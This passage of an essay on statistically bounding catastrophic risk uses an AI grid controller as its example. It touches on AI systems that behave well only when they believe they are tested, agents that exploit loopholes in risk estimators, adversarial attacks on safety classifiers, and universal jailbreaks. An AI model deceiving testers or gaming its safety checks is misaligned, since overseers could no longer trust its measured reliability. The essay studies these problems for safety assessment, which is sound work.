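- highest: 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.000001 ≈ one in 200

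The upper limit is a robust bound for this set of probabilities. It is also 5,000 times higher than the figure on the certificate.

The same approach works when the dependence between safeguards is unknown. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and there is no evidence about how their failures are related, we can say only that all ten fail together between 0% and 10% of the time. The ten together therefore guarantee no more protection than one of them alone.

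Giving a wide range is more honest than giving a single number, but it may not help anyone decide. The human operators' risk of one in 10,000 lies inside the range for the controller. A regulator who compares worst cases will keep the operators. A regulator who requires every probability in the set to favour a change will also keep them, but would keep the controller if it were already running. If the set admits every conceivable view, the range runs from zero to one and evidence can never narrow it, because the set will always include prior beliefs strong enough to outweigh the data. Somebody therefore has to decide which views to exclude, and may exclude the true probability.

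The range can still show where more work would help. Tightening the proof would barely lower the upper limit. If the model has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the controller is sure to match the human operators only if the risk of a blackout under a wrong model is below about 0.2% per year. Dividing the grid into regional islands, or keeping manual controls that work without the AI, might keep the risk that low even if nobody knows in advance what the model has left out.

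## How low a probability testing and rare-event estimation can establish

A trial on the real grid avoids the problem of an incomplete model, because real storms include whatever the engineers left out of it. If the controller runs long enough without causing a blackout, its record puts an upper limit on the risk. But establishing a limit of one in a million per year would take far longer than anyone can wait.

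### The rule of three

Suppose the controller has a probability p of causing a blackout in any given year, and the years are independent. The probability of n years without a blackout is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

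p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the yearly risk is at most one in a million would take about three million years of running the controller without a blackout. Thirty years without one would only show that the risk is below about 10% per year. If 200 countries ran the same controller and their grids failed independently, it would still take 15,000 years.

Even a good controller could fail such a test. If its true risk were exactly one in a million, it would have only a 5% chance of running for three million years without a blackout. With a tenth of that risk, its chance would be 74%. A single blackout would already have done the harm, and it would also raise the requirement to about 4.7 million years.

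### Ultra-reliable software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to fly aircraft. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

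One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, a system that runs once a second fails with a probability of about one in 100 million per hour. If the versions can fail together, that probability could be as high as 1% per hour. When researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict.

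Testing can't confirm at this level that versions fail independently, though it can reveal that they don't. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

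Butler and Finelli identify an exception. If a system makes only one decision a month and testers can try a decision every tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from more than a million years to 16 days. This might help with an emergency shutdown system, but not with a controller that acts every second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar limit by a Bayesian route. Suppose an observer starts with no information about the failure rate, in a particular mathematical sense, and watches the system run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t is then

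t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After thirty years without a blackout, the observer should therefore expect a 50% chance of a blackout in the next thirty years and about a 3% chance in the next year.

A good development method doesn't add much either. Under a similar assumption of ignorance, if a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system n times out of n, the probability that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in 12 chance that the next system won't be reliable enough.

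Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex products are extremely reliable. American telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. But people learned this from long use of many copies, and a regulator has to decide before the controller has any such history. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 reflects the same difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

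### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about how likely a system is to fail before they test it, from design reviews, proofs, simulations and experience with similar systems. A Bayesian analyst can express this knowledge as a prior distribution over all possible failure rates. But nobody knows enough to justify a complete distribution, so the analyst has to invent some of its details, and when tests produce few or no failures, those details may determine the result.

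Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial description of an assessor's prior beliefs. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) developed an early version for an expert who is uncertain of a claim about a system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to self-driving cars. In that version, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and gives a lower limit on the failure rate any real vehicle could achieve. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

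After n trials without a failure, the worst prior puts all of the belief θ at ε itself. It puts the remaining doubt just above p, the rate the assessor wants to claim. Bayes' rule then gives

confidence that the rate is at most p = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In the main example, p is the rate of fatal accidents for American drivers in 2013, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, and ε is a hundred times lower. The rule of three requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

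The same formula applies to the grid, where the claim is a yearly risk of at most one in a million and the engineering goal is one in 100 million.

| Prior confidence that the controller meets the goal | Clean years needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3 million |
| 90% | 750,000 |
| 94% | 190,000 |
| 95% | None |

Strong prior evidence can reduce the testing needed by millions of years, but only if it supplies nearly all the confidence. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a controller meets the limit, and then sees thirty years without a blackout, ends up 90.0003% confident. The increase is tiny because all the doubt in this calculation is about whether the blackout rate is just above the limit, and thirty years without a blackout are almost no evidence against that. They would be strong evidence against a rate of one blackout every decade.

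The most pessimistic prior also depends on what the regulator wants to know. Suppose the regulator asks for the expected risk in the next year instead of the confidence that the risk is below a limit. After thirty clean years, the expected risk is highest, at about one in 780, if the 10% of doubt is placed at a yearly risk of about 3%, which is high enough to matter and low enough to be consistent with the record. With the doubt placed just above one in a million, as in the table, the expected risk would appear to be one in nine million. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a worst-case prior for a different question produces optimistic errors.

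In this method, failure-free testing can't support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor expressed no belief about lower rates. After a failure, an assessor with a confident prior can also need more testing than an analyst who starts with all rates equally likely. To claim at most one fatal accident in about 243 million miles after one has happened, the assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles, while the analyst needs 1.15 billion. The assessor needs more because the worst case after a death is that a car that met the goal would almost never kill anyone, which makes the death strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

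### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo's driverless cars have a record of this kind. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

Injury crashes are common enough to measure over this mileage. If human drivers had one per million miles, a round figure chosen for illustration, they would have had 270 over the same distance, and Waymo's cars about 49. Chance might move the second number by roughly 14 either way, far too little to close the gap. An unfair choice of comparison drivers would be a more serious concern than the sample size.

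Deaths are much rarer. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have about three fatal accidents in 270 million miles. Even a record with no fatal accidents over that distance would not quite show, at 95% confidence, that the cars are no more deadly than human drivers. To show that they are a hundred times safer, Waymo would need about 27 billion miles without a death.

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune, several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

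The injury rate was of little help in predicting this behaviour. If a car meets such a closure once in a million miles, the cars would meet only 270 in 270 million miles. Even if they had handled every one correctly, the rule of three would allow a failure rate of about 1% per encounter. Cars with the same software may also make the same mistake at the same closure, so their encounters are not independent trials. Nobody was hurt, so the incidents would not have changed the injury rate, although a car that enters a closed road could hit the people working there.

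A mileage total also combines different roads and software versions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test miles as support for a reliability claim only if the tested software is the same version as the software the claim covers. Zhao and colleagues show how an assessor might reuse older evidence. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous than the first, the 69 million clean miles from the first city are enough for both. With 99% confidence, the second city needs another 19 million miles, and with 80% confidence it needs 170 million. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) also gives earlier driving partial weight. Both methods still require someone to judge how similar the old and new driving conditions are.

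*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that logs lacking detail about errors can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. The paper considers a safety monitor that can override a car's planned move. A log may show that the monitor made an error without showing whether it intervened needlessly or missed a danger.

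### Estimating failures that testing has not found

Some researchers hope to estimate the probability of a failure without waiting for it to happen. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* set out a programme for this in 2024. Its hypothetical example is an AI engineering assistant monitored by a second network, a catastrophe detector, that flags any suggestion likely to cause large-scale harm. The aim is to calculate how often the detector would flag the assistant's suggestions, even if testers have never found a request that produces a flagged suggestion.

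The proposed method estimates the probability that the detector raises an alarm. It starts with a distribution of requests and approximates, layer by layer, the resulting distribution of the network's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when 20 internal features are all extreme at once, and each is extreme 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability of an alarm is 10⁻⁴⁰. But if one request in a million makes all 20 extreme, the probability is at least 10⁻⁶.

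One reason for the programme is that an AI system might behave well only when it suspects it is being tested. Such a system might occasionally misjudge its situation, so it would be more likely to cause a catastrophe than a harmless system, even if testers never caught it. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that it did not yet know how to build a suitable detector. Its methods had also not outperformed importance sampling, an older technique that searches for failures directly.

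Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on a problem with known answers. They used three small language models and eight types of random input, such as fragments of Python code or strings of Spanish words. The rare event was a harmless one, in which the model chose one particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. Wu and Hilton measured token probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then estimated those probabilities with only 65,536 runs.

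Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. If testers make one type of storm a thousand times more frequent in a grid simulation, each blackout it causes counts as a thousandth of a blackout. The method works if the samples include the kinds of inputs that cause the event.

The alternative, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and extends it to values that no test produced. The better of two versions splits each set of activations into two parts and recombines parts from different runs, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. An engineer could similarly turn a thousand days of wind and electricity demand records into a million combinations by pairing the wind on one day with the demand on another. The resulting estimate of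 how often extreme wind and high demand coincide is reliable if the two are independent, but too low if the worst storms also bring the highest demand.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the formula p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. Importance sampling scored best, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Before scoring, however, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates, partly because many were zero, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

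They still see promise in extrapolation, because an output's probability can be easy to estimate even when finding an input that leads to it is infeasible. For example, if a model scrambles its input with a secure cryptographic function, the probability can be estimated by treating the function as random.

### The 2026 follow-ups

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models without the adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and so gave an estimate of zero. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

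Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event might consist of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has occurred. The method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this until some produce it. It was less biased than activation extrapolation, but its errors varied more from token to token. It also relies on a fitted distribution of activations, and they trace some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tail.

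The new method generally did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but activation extrapolation did better when underestimates carried a much heavier penalty. A regulator worried about catastrophe might therefore prefer activation extrapolation, even though it is less accurate. It tended to overestimate on three small models, but that doesn't guarantee it would do so on a large one.

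The Alignment Research Center has made progress on a simpler problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that needs no samples and is more efficient than random sampling on wide neural networks, both in theory and in experiments. But those networks are untrained, and the failures that worry regulators would come from what a network learns in training.

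*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies actual harmful answers from larger models, using 313 harmful requests and five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

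Angell and colleagues estimate these probabilities with less work by altering a model's activations to make it less safe, collecting its answers, and weighting each by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates match those from ordinary sampling but need only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. About 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. The altered model must produce the same kinds of harm as the original, or the estimate may miss some of them. Even an innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others.

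### Forecasting from hundreds of queries to thousands

A developer may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, to predict harmful behaviour across the larger number of requests. They measure each request's elicitation probability, how often the model would respond to it with the harmful behaviour, and then examine how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of requests increases.

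The method converts each elicitation probability P into a score, −ln(−ln P), and assumes that in the extreme tail this score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. It fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. Suppose the worst request in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in requests, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst in 10,000 and one in ten for the worst in 100,000. If the second measurement had been 10⁻⁵, the forecast for the worst in 100,000 would have been about one in 90.

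Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of a specific harmful text. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores.

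In a smaller and more realistic test, which looked for useful instructions anywhere in an answer, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. No forecast covered more than a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but an error in the slope of the line affects the forecast more the further the line is extended.

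### Bounds, estimates and new abilities

The rule of three gives an upper bound at a stated confidence level if the trials are independent and resemble future use. Conservative Bayesian inference also gives a bound, but only for someone who can justify the prior belief. The methods for rare outputs and the extreme-value forecasts give estimates, and their accuracy in past experiments does not limit how wrong they could be in the next case.

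Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are correct on average over many repetitions, but this alone does not put a bound on the true probability. A method that returns zero 999 times out of 1,000, and a thousand times the true probability once, is also unbiased. An analyst can get a bound from importance sampling by proving a limit on the weights it gives to individual failures, but the bound will be loose if that limit is.

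New abilities are a problem for all these methods because they can cause failures that the earlier system could not. A century of river levels contains no information about the flood that would follow the collapse of a dam built last year. No AI model before 2026 had completed the simulated network attack that Claude Mythos Preview completed in most of its attempts. An analyst fitting a curve to the earlier models' results would have had no successes from which to estimate its success rate.

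The same could happen on the grid if the controller ran for thirty years without being able to override the manual breakers and an update then gave it that ability. The old record would still help to show how it handles storms, but not how it would use the breakers. More data from before the update would reduce uncertainty about the old risks but not about the new one. Jones and colleagues leave this kind of change to future work, noting that people may use models in new settings as the models' abilities improve and that adversaries may adapt their requests.

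Operators can limit the damage from failures that testing misses by expanding deployment in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work on self-driving cars in which each period of safe operation supports a somewhat larger deployment. A regulator could likewise let the controller run one regional island first, where a blackout would kill fewer people and neighbouring regions could send help. This trial could reveal failures that develop within one region, but not those that spread only when the whole national network is connected.

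## Probability bounds when an adversary chooses the conditions

Tests, simulations and forecasts all estimate how often failures happen under conditions that arise on their own, such as storms hitting a power grid. A saboteur who can choose the conditions looks for the ones that the grid's controller handles worst. The estimates can then be irrelevant even though the controller itself has not been changed.

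### Average, maximum and game value

Suppose the controller rebalances the whole network once a year, under one of a million equally likely patterns of demand. It handles every pattern correctly except one, which always leads to a blackout. Let P(x) be the probability of pattern x and f(x) the chance of a blackout under it. There are three ways to summarise the risk.

| Measure | Formula | Value for this grid |
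|---|---|---|
| Average | sum of P(x) × f(x) over all patterns | One in a million |
| Maximum over inputs | largest f(x) | 1 |
| Game value | largest Pr(H) that any permitted opponent strategy can force | Depends on what the opponent can do |

The regulator's certificate correctly gives the average, but a saboteur who knows the fatal pattern and can produce it is certain to succeed. With a copy of the controller and a simulator that tries a thousand patterns a second, the saboteur could test all million in 17 minutes. The regulator could run the same search and fix the fault. But a real grid has far too many patterns to test them all, and the regulator would have to find every fault to stop a saboteur who needs only one.

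The maximum describes an opponent who can produce any pattern at will. Most opponents control much less, and the game value allows for that. Suppose a saboteur can force one rebalancing a day and can influence demand just enough to get a random pattern from a group of 1,000 that includes the fatal one. Each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a blackout, so the chance over a year is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31%

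The game value can exceed the maximum. If the worst pattern caused a blackout 1% of the time, the maximum would be 1%, but a saboteur who could produce that pattern every day would have a 97% chance of causing a blackout within a year. A limit on the game value is a robust bound whose stated set contains opponents, so the certificate has to list what they can see, what they can change and how often they can try.

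Secret randomness helps the defender. Suppose the controller has two ways of rebalancing the network, each with a different fatal pattern, and tosses a coin to choose between them. The average risk is still one in a million, but a saboteur who has to choose a pattern before the toss now has only a 50% chance of succeeding in a single attempt. Two well-established kinds of guarantee use randomness in this way.

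### Randomised smoothing

Attackers can often make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture so slightly that people don't notice. Researchers proposed many defences that later failed against stronger attacks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves that no sufficiently small change can alter the answer.

Their method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with spread σ. Let p_A be a lower limit on the probability of the most common answer and p_B an upper limit on the probability of any other. The answer then stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

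R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 99% and p_B is 1%, then R is about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels each, out of 255.

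The formula works because changing the picture slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies only a short distance, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The move can therefore change the answer for only a limited share of the copies, whatever classifier is used. Cohen and colleagues calculate that share for the worst possible classifier. The method can handle very large neural networks because it doesn't require understanding how the real classifier works.

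The guarantee covers the worst change within the radius, but it still has a confidence level, because the probabilities are estimated from a sample of noisy copies. In most of the experiments the sample had 100,000 copies, and the chance of certifying too large a radius was at most 0.1%. That would be far too high where an error could be catastrophic, but if every copy gives the same answer, only three times as many copies are needed to reduce it to one in a billion for the same radius.

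Certifying a larger radius takes many more copies. Even if the classifier gives the same answer for all 100,000 copies, the largest radius the method can certify is about 3.8σ, and 6σ would take about seven billion copies. Increasing σ also enlarges the radius, but the extra noise makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best classifier for a radius of 0.5 gave correct and certified answers for 49% of the pictures, while the best for a radius of 3 did so for 12%. Accuracy without any attack or certificate also fell from 67% to 44%.

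An attacker can also choose a change inside the radius that leaves the two leading answers almost tied, so the method often returns no answer. That may be harmless in a photo app, but a grid controller that gets no answer during a storm needs a safe backup.

The certificate also covers only changes that are small by this measure. A grid controller's decision with a radius of 1 would withstand a saboteur who shifted 99 sensor readings by 0.1 units each, but it might not withstand one who shifted a single reading by 2 units. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions for regions of other shapes, along with a series of negative results about the method. All versions guarantee only that the answer stays the same, whether or not it was correct.

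### Cryptography and the 2026 attacks

Cryptographers consider a much wider range of attacks. A typical guarantee is that any attacker who can perform at most T steps of computation will succeed with probability at most ε. The attacker may use any method, including one that nobody has thought of yet. The probability comes mainly from the random choice of the defender's secret key. For example, an attacker who makes a trillion guesses at a 128-bit key has about a three in 10²⁷ chance of finding it.

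This figure covers only guessing. To cover every other method, cryptographers usually have to assume that some mathematical problem has no fast solution, which they call a hardness assumption. The main evidence for it is that experts have tried for years to find one and failed.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview weakened one such assumption. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message, and its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate in a US government standards competition and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Earlier research had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's underlying mathematical structure could attack the scheme. The model found a usable symmetry and developed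 the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

A new method reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. If the chance of success is proportional to the work done, an attacker who can run 2³⁸ steps had a one in 67 million chance under the old estimate. With the new method, the same attacker can expect to succeed, although neither the scheme nor the attacker's computing power has changed.

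The damage was limited because nobody had deployed HAWK. The new attack is still impractical against larger keys, and doubling the key size would restore the intended security, though it would remove much of the scheme's appeal. The model also made an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster. That version has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, and the attack needs too much data for anyone to carry it out, so the full cipher is still assumed to be secure.

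It can also be hard to tell whether an assumption has weakened. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the code for the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers keys, while a subtle improvement like the one for AES is harder to check. The model took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it worked.

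In the formula of Ord and colleagues, a hardness assumption is part of the argument that may be unsound. If the assumption fails, it fails for all users at once. Cryptographers prepare for this by inviting public attacks, choosing longer keys than they think they need and developing alternative schemes. A grid controller has no known setting comparable to key length that would predictably make its fatal inputs harder to find. A certificate that relies on nobody finding those inputs must also allow for attackers who use AI to search.

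### The dispute over terrorism risk

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted methods that engineers had developed for nuclear accidents. It assessed terrorism with the formula

risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds × consequences

Ezell and colleagues defended this approach in 2010, arguing that probabilities based on current knowledge work the same way for terrorism as for natural hazards. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that terrorists can study the defences, and even the risk assessment, before deciding what to do.

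Suppose experts rank five possible terrorist attacks from most to least likely. If the terrorists avoid the top two because the defenders will be ready, and the bottom two because they would probably fail, they will choose the third, and the ranking will be wrong because they responded to it. If they instead choose the top-ranked attack because the experts consider it the most likely to succeed, the ranking will correctly predict the attack even if the experts ranked the five at random.

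Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem. In another example, terrorists can attempt plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Success would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or the deaths from each plan to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts that the terrorists will choose plan B because it is more likely to succeed, and recommends putting all the protection there. But if the terrorists can find out beforehand that plan B would fail, they will switch to plan A.

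| What the terrorists can find out | Expected deaths, all protection on B | Expected deaths, protection split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would succeed (they choose A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

For the second case, Brown and Cox calculate that protecting B saves 540,000 lives and splitting the protection saves 576,000. The other figures follow from their assumptions. Brown and Cox recommend the option with the lowest expected loss in the worst case, which here is splitting the protection. However, if the terrorists can't find out anything useful, splitting leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than protecting B.

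They also claim that the risk is lowest when the terrorists can research both plans, because only then is there a chance of no attack. But their numbers don't support this. Well-informed terrorists attack 72% of the time and always succeed, while uninformed ones always attack but succeed only 60% of the time, so a successful attack is more likely when the terrorists are well informed.

Past attacks can mislead the defender too. Brown and Cox imagine records in which 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B attacks did, so type A looks like the greater danger. The terrorists know, but the defender doesn't, that elite members carried out most of the type A attacks. Elite members succeeded in 50% of their type A attacks and 91% of their type B attacks, while ordinary members succeeded in 5% and 10%. If the defender strengthens protection against type A, both groups may switch to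 type B, which works better for them.

In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) quote Ezell's reply that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when they estimate the probability of an attack. They answer that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. Ezell also objected that toy examples don't prove the proposed alternatives would work for terrorism risk analysis on a realistic scale. Brown and Cox respond that a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

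They are right about the general claim, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula leads to bad decisions in practice. Their own method also relies on the same intelligence analysts to list what the terrorists might know. That task is less demanding, though, because the analysts only have to say what is possible, without assigning it a single probability.

A safety certificate is a stronger claim than a budget recommendation, so the objection matters more for certificates. Suppose analysts estimate that saboteurs will attack the grid once in 100,000 years and that an attack would have a 10% chance of causing a national blackout. The product is one in a million per year, but this is not a bound, because the saboteurs decide how often to attack and may attack because they have learned of the 10% chance. A regulator could instead limit the probability that an attack, if it happens,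 causes a blackout. Brown and Cox similarly recommend making infrastructure more resilient. For a power grid, they would ask whether losing a substation could lead to a widespread blackout, and spend less effort guessing whether terrorists will attack it.

### The optimiser's curse

Even without a saboteur or a hostile goal, the controller can also pick out the cases where a risk estimate is wrong, just by comparing many plans and choosing the one that looks best.

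Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is correct on average. The same applies to choosing the lowest estimated risk. Suppose the controller has three plans, and each has a true risk of 10 in a million. The estimator gives each plan a risk of either 5 or 15 in a million, with equal probability, so it is right on average. All three estimates will be 15 only one time in eight. The average estimate for the chosen plan is therefore

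(7/8 × 5) + (1/8 × 15) = 6.25 in a million

The true risk is still 10 in a million. With ten plans to choose from, the average estimate for the chosen plan falls to about 5.01 in a million.

Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the estimator misses a fatal hazard in one plan out of 1,000 and rates those plans as the safest of all. If its errors are independent and the controller compares 10,000 plans, there is a 99.995% chance that at least one has a missed hazard, and the controller will choose such a plan. The estimator will therefore almost always be wrong about the plan the controller carries out, even though it is right about 99.9% of plans.

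Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to adjust the estimates before comparing them. If one plan in 10,000 really is exceptionally safe, and one in 1,000 only looks that way because of an error, then ten out of 11 plans that look exceptionally safe are dangerous. The lecture *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025) accepts that this removes the curse but asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. It suggests "satisficing", or looking for a plan that is good enough instead of the one with the best estimate.

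Settling for a good enough plan can help a great deal. Suppose about 5,000 of the 10,000 plans meet the risk limit and another ten only appear to. If the controller picks at random from all the plans that appear to meet it, the chance of picking a dangerous one is about 0.2%. This is still much too high for a catastrophe, and it depends on the choice being random. If the controller instead picks the cheapest plan that seems safe enough, and ignoring a hazard makes a plan cheaper, it will again tend to choose a dangerous one.

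Training may also favour dangerous actions that a risk estimator wrongly rates as safe, if the agent earns rewards only for actions that pass the estimator's check. Bengio and colleagues' open problems for their Bayesian guardrail include how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Their theoretical bound covers every action at once, so the agent's choice of action can't invalidate it. But the bound applies only to the exact calculation, and a neural network that approximates that calculation may have errors the agent can exploit.

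An accuracy test on randomly chosen actions would therefore provide little evidence about the agent's behaviour. Developers would need to measure the estimator's errors on the actions the agent proposes, and measure them again whenever further training changes the agent.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers search for a system's failures themselves and train it on the ones they find. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested this technique as a way to avoid even a single catastrophic failure. Christiano proposed the project after arguing that average performance is not enough for powerful systems.

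Ziegler and colleagues used fictional injuries as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. One language model added a sentence to a piece of fan fiction, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. Contractors wrote passages containing injuries that the classifier missed, first unaided and later with a tool that suggested wording changes. Another language model paraphrased some of their examples to produce more. The researchers then trained new versions of the classifier on these failures.

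With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, they took an average of 20 minutes to fool the original and 44 minutes to fool the final one. The remaining failures tended to involve milder or less direct injuries.

On ordinary text, adversarial training made no measurable difference. Both the original and the final classifier missed two of 2,447 injurious sentences, and one intermediate version missed three. Two misses are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 0.26%. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of this reliability to a very strict setting, under which the classifiers also blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences. Blocking them barely affected the quality of the stories because the first model could try again, but a grid controller can't always wait for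 another suggestion.

The two kinds of result illustrate the gap between an average and a game value. If the search times follow an exponential distribution, a contractor with the tool and an hour to search has a 99% chance of fooling the original classifier and a 90% chance of fooling the final one. Doubling the search time is progress, but it hardly changes the outcome against a patient attacker.

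In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview with Filan, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" and thought other kinds of attack probably still worked. He also explained why a developer needs both measurements. Adversarial examples roughly test for a deceptive AI system that behaves well until something shows that it is no longer in training. Only a very low failure rate on ordinary inputs would guard against a system that misbehaves at random, too rarely for training to reveal it.

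Safeguards on commercial AI models have since become harder to defeat. Computer Weekly reported that, over several generations of models, the time testers at the UK's AI Security Institute needed to find a "universal jailbreak" (a general way around a model's safety rules) had risen from minutes to several hours. But every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025.

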